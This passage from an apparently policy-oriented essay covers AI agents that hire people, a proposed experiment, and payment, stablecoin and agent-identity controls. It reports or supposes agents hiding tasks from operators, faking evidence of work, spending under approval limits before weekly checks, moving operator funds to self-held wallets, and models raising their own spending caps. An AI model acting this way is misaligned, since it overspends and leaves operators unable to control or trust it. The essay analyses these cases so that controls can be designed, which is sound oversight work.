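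It is less certain that better agents would win trust more easily. A more persuasive agent may reassure workers, but every widely reported fraud by an agent would make people more suspicious of the next agent. Legal identity depends on laws and company rules, so a better model wouldn't change it.

Whether the operator supports the task matters at least as much as the agent's ability. An operator who supports it can supply money, a name and an explanation, so the agent needs none of its own. If the operator would forbid the task, money that the operator can't block becomes much more valuable, and it may be nearly necessary for repeated work by strangers with no interest in the result.

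Even then the agent needs more than money. It runs on a computer that somebody can switch off, so it must hide what it is doing from the operator. Cold Takes suggests that AI systems might fake evidence of useful work while pursuing their own plans on a company's servers. Doing that takes skill at deception and hacking, and an agent without those skills could not make up for the lack by paying a stranger.

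A small hidden task is easier. If an operator lets an agent spend $100 without approval and checks the account once a week, the agent can pay for three errands at $29.50 each before anyone looks, without a secret wallet or a stolen fortune. An operator who objects can stop the agent only if they learn of the errands in time.

### An experiment

Existing evidence doesn't separate the effects of money, identity and skill. Luna had a large budget and a company's name, while most posters on RentAHuman had an unknown budget and an unverified name. An experiment could separate these effects by giving agents the same job and changing one condition at a time, then several together.

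The job might be to get as many photographs as possible of particular shopfronts in one week, through a marketplace, at $25 each. Researchers could vary three conditions:

- The budget would be $100, which covers 3 jobs, or $300, which covers 10.
- Workers would see either an unverified name or the name of a verified company with a working phone number.
- The agent would use either an older model or a current one, with the same tools and instructions.

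These make eight combinations, so 20 runs of each would total 160 runs and cost at most $32,000 in pay and fees. Researchers would assign the towns at random so that one model didn't get all the places with the most workers. They would also put the money in escrow themselves in every run, because a company card would reveal the company's name to anyone who saw the payment.

The agent's approval shouldn't count as proof of success. Zhu and Cai call a result verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it. The researchers could send somebody to a random sample of the shops and count a photograph as usable only if it matched what that person saw. They should also record how many people applied, whom the agent accepted and who finished the job, because an agent that got 40 applications and accepted nobody has a different problem from one that got none.

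Some imaginary results show why testing the conditions together matters:

| Budget | Name that workers see | Model | Usable photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Unverified | Older | 1 |
| $300 | Unverified | Older | 1 |
| $100 | Verified company | Older | 2 |
| $100 | Unverified | Current | 3 |
| $300 | Unverified | Current | 8 |

Tripling the budget adds nothing with the older model and five photographs with the current one. A researcher who tested only the older model would conclude that money doesn't matter. Skill is the binding constraint until the agent can use all three jobs it can afford, and after that, money is. If tripling the budget had helped both models equally under either name, that would be good evidence for the claim about money.

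*Diagon* (2026) comes close to this design. It describes a programmable labour market in which language models from different families post tasks, see one another's reputations and submit sealed bids with a price and a proposal. The agents can't do their own tasks, so they have to trade. If a task attracts no bids, its reward rises until an agent accepts it. The paper measures how often the completed work passes a test and how unequal the agents' balances become.

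But the workers in *Diagon* are also AI agents, so they don't have to travel to a shop and have no reason to fear that a strange client will involve them in a crime. An experiment with people could use the same rising rewards, for example by adding $10 each day to the pay for any job that nobody has applied for. This would show whether more money would fill the job or whether people refuse it at any pay the agent can afford.

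The researchers would have to tell workers that they were in a study and that the client might be a program. This could change how people behave, because someone who knows that a university is watching may trust the client more. The researchers should also set aside money that the agent can't see, so that everyone who does the job gets paid even if the agent wrongly rejects their work.

A second version could replace the photographs with a longer task, such as measuring the growth of a tray of seedlings every day for a month. If money mostly limits short errands, the extra budget should help much less on this task than a better model does. Researchers couldn't ethically run a version with real crimes, so evidence about crimes will have to come from court cases and incident investigations. That evidence will be biased towards failed plans, because successful ones are less likely to be discovered.

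## Could controls on payments stop an agent from hiring people?

An agent pursuing a task its operator would forbid probably needs money to get strangers to work on it repeatedly. Banks, card companies and other firms handle most such payments and can refuse them, so controls on payments might prevent hiring that the operator can't prevent. But a firm can refuse a payment only for a reason it can detect, and most of these firms don't see what job the payment is for.

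### Who can refuse to pay a worker?

An agent that owes a photographer in Nairobi $25 could send her USDC directly or pay by card through a marketplace. The table lists who could refuse to process the payment and their usual duties under US law. A Kenyan exchange or bank would follow Kenyan law.

| Who can refuse | Route | What it can see | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet provider | USDC | The user's login, both addresses and the amount | To apply sanctions |
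| Stablecoin issuer | USDC | Addresses and amounts, often without names | To apply sanctions and obey orders to freeze tokens |
| Exchange where she sells the USDC | USDC | Her identity and the address that paid her | To apply sanctions, check her identity and report suspicious transactions |
| Card network and the operator's bank | Card | The cardholder, the merchant and the amount | To apply sanctions; the bank must also check the cardholder's identity and report suspicious transactions |
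| Marketplace | Card | The task, the messages, the photograph and both accounts | To apply sanctions; its payment processor checks her identity |
| Her bank | Both | Her identity and the firm that sent the money | To apply sanctions, check her identity and report suspicious transactions |

Complying with sanctions is the strictest of these duties. A US firm can be liable for dealing with a sanctioned person even if it had no reason to suspect anything, according to *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule from FinCEN and OFAC, the US Treasury offices that deal with financial crime and sanctions. But sanctions lists name particular people, organisations and addresses, so an address that an agent has just created won't be on one.

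Normally, only the marketplace can read the task. If an agent posts a listing for three strangers to note where somebody goes, the marketplace could notice, but the operator's bank sees only three payments of $29.50 to a website. If the agent finds the workers itself and pays them in USDC, none of the firms handling the money sees the task. Screening listings is therefore a better way to find a dangerous job, and payment records are more useful for finding out who ordered it.

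To stop a particular hire, a refusal also has to come before the work is done. If the agent's card fails when it tries to put the $25 in escrow, the photographer doesn't take the job. But if her exchange blocks her account the next day, the agent already has the photograph and she bears the loss. Late refusals could still reduce hiring over time, because workers would avoid clients whose payments get stuck, but an agent could look for workers who haven't heard about the problem.

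### Identity checks and the travel rule

US regulators divide stablecoin transactions into a primary market, where the issuer deals directly with a customer, and a secondary market, where others transfer the tokens among themselves. A transfer from an agent's wallet to a worker's belongs to the secondary market. FinCEN and OFAC note that many issuers deal mainly with a few large firms, such as exchanges, which then serve everyone else.

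The stablecoin issuer checks the exchange's identity, and the exchange checks the worker's. Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, reports that US agencies proposed keeping this arrangement in June 2026 by requiring issuers to identify only their direct customers. The agencies provisionally rejected a "global" duty to check everyone who uses a token because they considered it unfeasible.

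The photographer would still face an identity check only when she cashes out. The agent's operator probably passed one when buying the USDC. But if the agent earned its USDC or received it as a gift, it may have a balance that no identified person bought for it.

Under the "travel rule", a financial firm sending a transfer above a certain size must tell the next firm who is sending the money and who should receive it. CoinDesk (2024) gives the US threshold as $3,000 and describes a 2020 plan to lower it to $250. That plan covered transfers across US borders and would have applied the requirements to cryptocurrency. FinCEN withdrew it in 2026, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

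A $25 payment is less than 1% of the current threshold and would have been a tenth of the lower one. The rule might apply to a $4,000 payment for a month of laboratory work, but it would create a record of the payment, not necessarily stop it. It also relies on a regulated firm to collect the details.

Self-held wallets, whose users keep their own keys, are mostly outside these rules. In 2020 FinCEN proposed requiring banks and money services businesses to verify customers and file reports when a transaction involved such a wallet. It withdrew the proposal on 19 August 2024 (Troutman Pepper, *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets*).

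The Digital Chamber, a cryptocurrency lobby group, claimed that the proposal would ultimately have banned transfers between individuals. That seems exaggerated, since according to Troutman Pepper the duties would have fallen on regulated firms. The group's practical objection is stronger, because an exchange can identify its own customer but often cannot reliably check who controls the wallet at the other end.

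### The GENIUS Act and frozen tokens

The GENIUS Act, which became US law on 18 July 2025, regulates stablecoins meant for payments. From 18 January 2027, an issuer will need federal or state authorisation, and from 18 July 2028 exchanges and similar firms may not deal in stablecoins that do not meet the rules, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

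The act requires issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate the law. They must also be able to carry out a "lawful order", such as a seizure warrant, that identifies particular tokens or an account. FinCEN and OFAC propose that both duties cover the secondary market, so an order could apply to tokens in an agent's own wallet even if nobody knew who ran the agent.

An issuer can freeze tokens because it controls the smart contract that records everyone's balance, and can make that contract refuse transfers from a particular address. Some issuers can also "burn" tokens, which permanently removes them from circulation, and issue the same amount to another address. US courts regularly order issuers to do this to move tokens to a government-controlled wallet, and some issuers have replaced victims' stolen money in the same way.

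In principle, a court could order this to help the unpaid supplier in the snack machine example. The machine's USDC is locked in sealed hardware, but the new tokens would go to an address somebody can use. The published examples mostly concern crime, so it's unclear whether a court would do the same for an ordinary debt.

Suppose an agent moves $10,000 of its operator's USDC to an address only the agent controls, and starts paying 40 workers a day $25 each. If the operator needs three days to get a court order and have it carried out, the agent will already have paid 120 workers. The issuer can then freeze the remaining $7,000 and prevent up to 280 more payments. But an agent with only $100 could spend it all on four workers before anyone went to court. Nobody could freeze ether this way, because it has no issuer.

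An issuer usually won't act without some legal reason. The proposal wouldn't make it decide for itself whether a transfer is illegal, or block a transfer when no law or order requires it to. So an operator who reports a runaway agent may have to wait for a court, although the issuer could choose to act sooner.

Issuers also wouldn't have to search the secondary market for suspicious transfers. FinCEN and OFAC would require them to report suspicious activity involving at least $5,000 in their direct dealings, but judged that the burden of a wider duty would outweigh its benefits. An issuer sees every transfer of its token but sometimes can't tell who is behind one, so it might send the authorities many reports with little useful information. That reasoning seems sound for payments for $25 errands, which look like millions of other small transfers.

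Freezing has worked against much larger sums. In June 2025 the US Justice Department applied to seize more than $225.3 million in stablecoins linked to investment fraud. The authorities are much more likely to pursue a case of that size than a few $25 errands, unless one of the errands leads to a serious crime.

The detailed rules were still incomplete in November 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued its final rule on 21 October. That rule covers matters such as reserves and redemption, and leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate one, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule, Establishing a Federal Framework for Payment*. Keely (2026) reports in *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK* that the Treasury had sent its own rules on money laundering to the White House for final approval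 by 19 November.

The April proposal would take effect 12 months after the final version, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). If the Treasury keeps that delay, the new duties will start at the end of 2027 at the earliest. Until then, issuers still have to apply sanctions and obey court orders.

### How the UK treats payments by agents

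It is unclear whether a payment made by an agent has the customer's consent under UK law. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require explicit consent, a rule written for people making deliberate decisions (Payment Expert, 2026). In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK payment firms, named payments by agents as an open policy question for the first time in a formal statement of its priorities, but it did not change any rules.

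Payment firms must also authenticate the payer with at least two independent elements, such as a password and a fingerprint, and make the payer aware of the amount and the recipient. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests ways an agent might meet these requirements. The customer could pass the checks once, when setting up the agent, or approve a list of merchants that need no further authentication. Such a list is much less useful to an agent that hires strangers directly than to one that always buys from the same supermarket, because each worker is a new recipient.

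The FCA has also told firms to prepare for customers who use agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms should work out how to recognise an agent and what it may do, and consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a wallet it controls. Each firm decides for itself, so one bank may allow a payment that another refuses.

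The government wants clearer rules and has consulted on a new law in HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation*, which describes agents' payments as a major opportunity for the UK. The proposals would also bring some stablecoins under the same rules as ordinary payments. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *UK Payment Services Regulation* (2026) explains that this would apply to stablecoins issued in the UK or in countries the UK recognises. The consent rules would then cover an agent's payments in those stablecoins when made through a regulated firm.

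In October 2026 the FCA promised to work with industry and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) says that firms' duty to report major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Those reports could eventually provide evidence, now missing, of how often payment controls stop an agent from doing harm.

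### Know your agent

"Know your agent" schemes apply customer identity checks to software. The UK Treasury plans to include them in a "trust framework" for agents' payments, along with rules on liability, according to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review, which the FCA published in July, says firms need to know who authorised an agent and what authority it has.

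Mastercard already registers agents for card payments. A more general scheme could work like this:

1. The operator passes an identity check with a registrar.
2. The registrar signs a credential that links the operator to the agent's public key and may state what the agent is allowed to do.
3. The agent presents the credential with a payment or job offer and signs the request with its private key.
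4. The bank, marketplace or worker checks both signatures and asks the registrar whether the credential is still valid.

With such a credential, the photographer would know whom to sue, but not whether the photograph is for an estate agent or a burglar. The credential also doesn't show whether the operator knows about this particular job, and an agent tricked by a malicious email would present the same credential.

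Registration would make some hidden plans harder to carry out. In the stalking example, three workers each receive an errand that looks harmless. If the same registered agent ordered all three errands through one marketplace, the marketplace could link them and ask the operator for an explanation. A registrar could also cancel the agent's credential, which would stop it from using any service that requires one.

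A dishonest operator could still pay someone to register, and the applications on RentAHuman for jobs opening verified accounts suggest that a borrowed identity may be fairly cheap. Registration should work better against an agent that has gone beyond its instructions, because an honest operator has no reason to help it hide.

### Jobs that payment controls don't reach

Operators can also set their own spending limits, but keeping an agent's balance small limits its spending more reliably. *I-HITL*, a study from Cornell Tech and Yale (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, October 2026), found that nine of ten models raised their own spending cap in at least one run.

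The reach of outside controls depends on how the agent gets the work done:

| How the agent gets a shopfront photographed | What payment controls can do |
|---|---|
| It hires a stranger through a marketplace that takes cards | Several regulated firms can refuse, and at least one has usually checked each side's identity |
| It sends a stranger USDC from a self-held wallet | The issuer can freeze the tokens, and an exchange can refuse to convert them |
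| It orders the photograph from a company with the operator's card | Very little, because the payment looks like any other purchase |
| It asks one of the operator's employees | Nothing, because the wages don't depend on the task |
| It persuades a volunteer | Nothing, because nobody pays |

Self-held wallets weaken payment controls but don't remove them, because most workers will still need a regulated firm to cash out. If an agent hired 1,000 people this way, hundreds of exchange accounts could receive money from the same address, which investigators could trace. Hiring three people would leave much less evidence, so payment controls are more useful against large hidden operations than against a few errands.

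Payment controls are least effective when the operator approves of the job. Andon Labs pays the staff of the shop its agent manages, and the company's bank has no reason to object. If an operator uses an agent to commit a crime, the payments may look just as ordinary, but controls could help the police identify the operator afterwards, as they would if a person had placed the orders.

### The price of stricter controls

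Payments for harmful jobs are probably rare among small payments, so a filter meant to catch them would mostly stop harmless ones. Suppose agents make a million payments to workers and ten are for something harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful payments and wrongly stops 1% of the rest would catch nine and delay about 10,000 harmless ones, or more than 1,100 for each harmful payment caught. If the payments averaged $25, the filter would delay about $250,000 in honest workers' wages.

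Stricter checks would also reduce privacy, especially on a public blockchain. Once someone knows that an address belongs to the photographer, they can see every payment it has received. A public register linking agents' addresses to their operators would let a company's competitors see which suppliers it uses and how much it pays them. A registrar could keep the names private and disclose them only to the parties to a payment or under a court order. But its records would still be valuable, and somebody might steal them.

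People without identity documents would lose the most from checks on workers. Today an agent can hire a photographer who has no documents and pay her in USDC, but she couldn't take the job if every wallet required an identity check. Nobody could learn from her documents why the agent wants the photograph, so excluding her would do little to prevent harm.

Payment controls would also hinder lawful uses of agents. Breckenridge and colleagues report that some banks cannot tell authorised agents from rogue ones, so they have begun to block agents or let them only view accounts. This protects customers from rogue agents, but it also stops someone from using an agent to pay a plumber. In the UK, the law firm Freshfields has asked whether banks' duty to act in their customers' interests might require them to accommodate such payments. A bank could face complaints whether it accepts an agent's payment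 or refuses it.

Asking the customer to approve every payment would avoid some of these problems, but it would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Registering agents might preserve more of that benefit, because a bank that recognises an agent and its limits has less reason to block it entirely. But registration would burden individuals and small firms if each bank or marketplace demanded a different credential.

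For marketplaces, checking clients makes more sense than adding checks on workers. The client chooses the task, and a site like RentAHuman has far fewer clients than workers. It could require an agent's operator to verify their identity before the agent posts its first job. Some clients with good reasons for anonymity, such as a journalist investigating a shop, would leave, and dishonest ones might move to a site with weaker checks.
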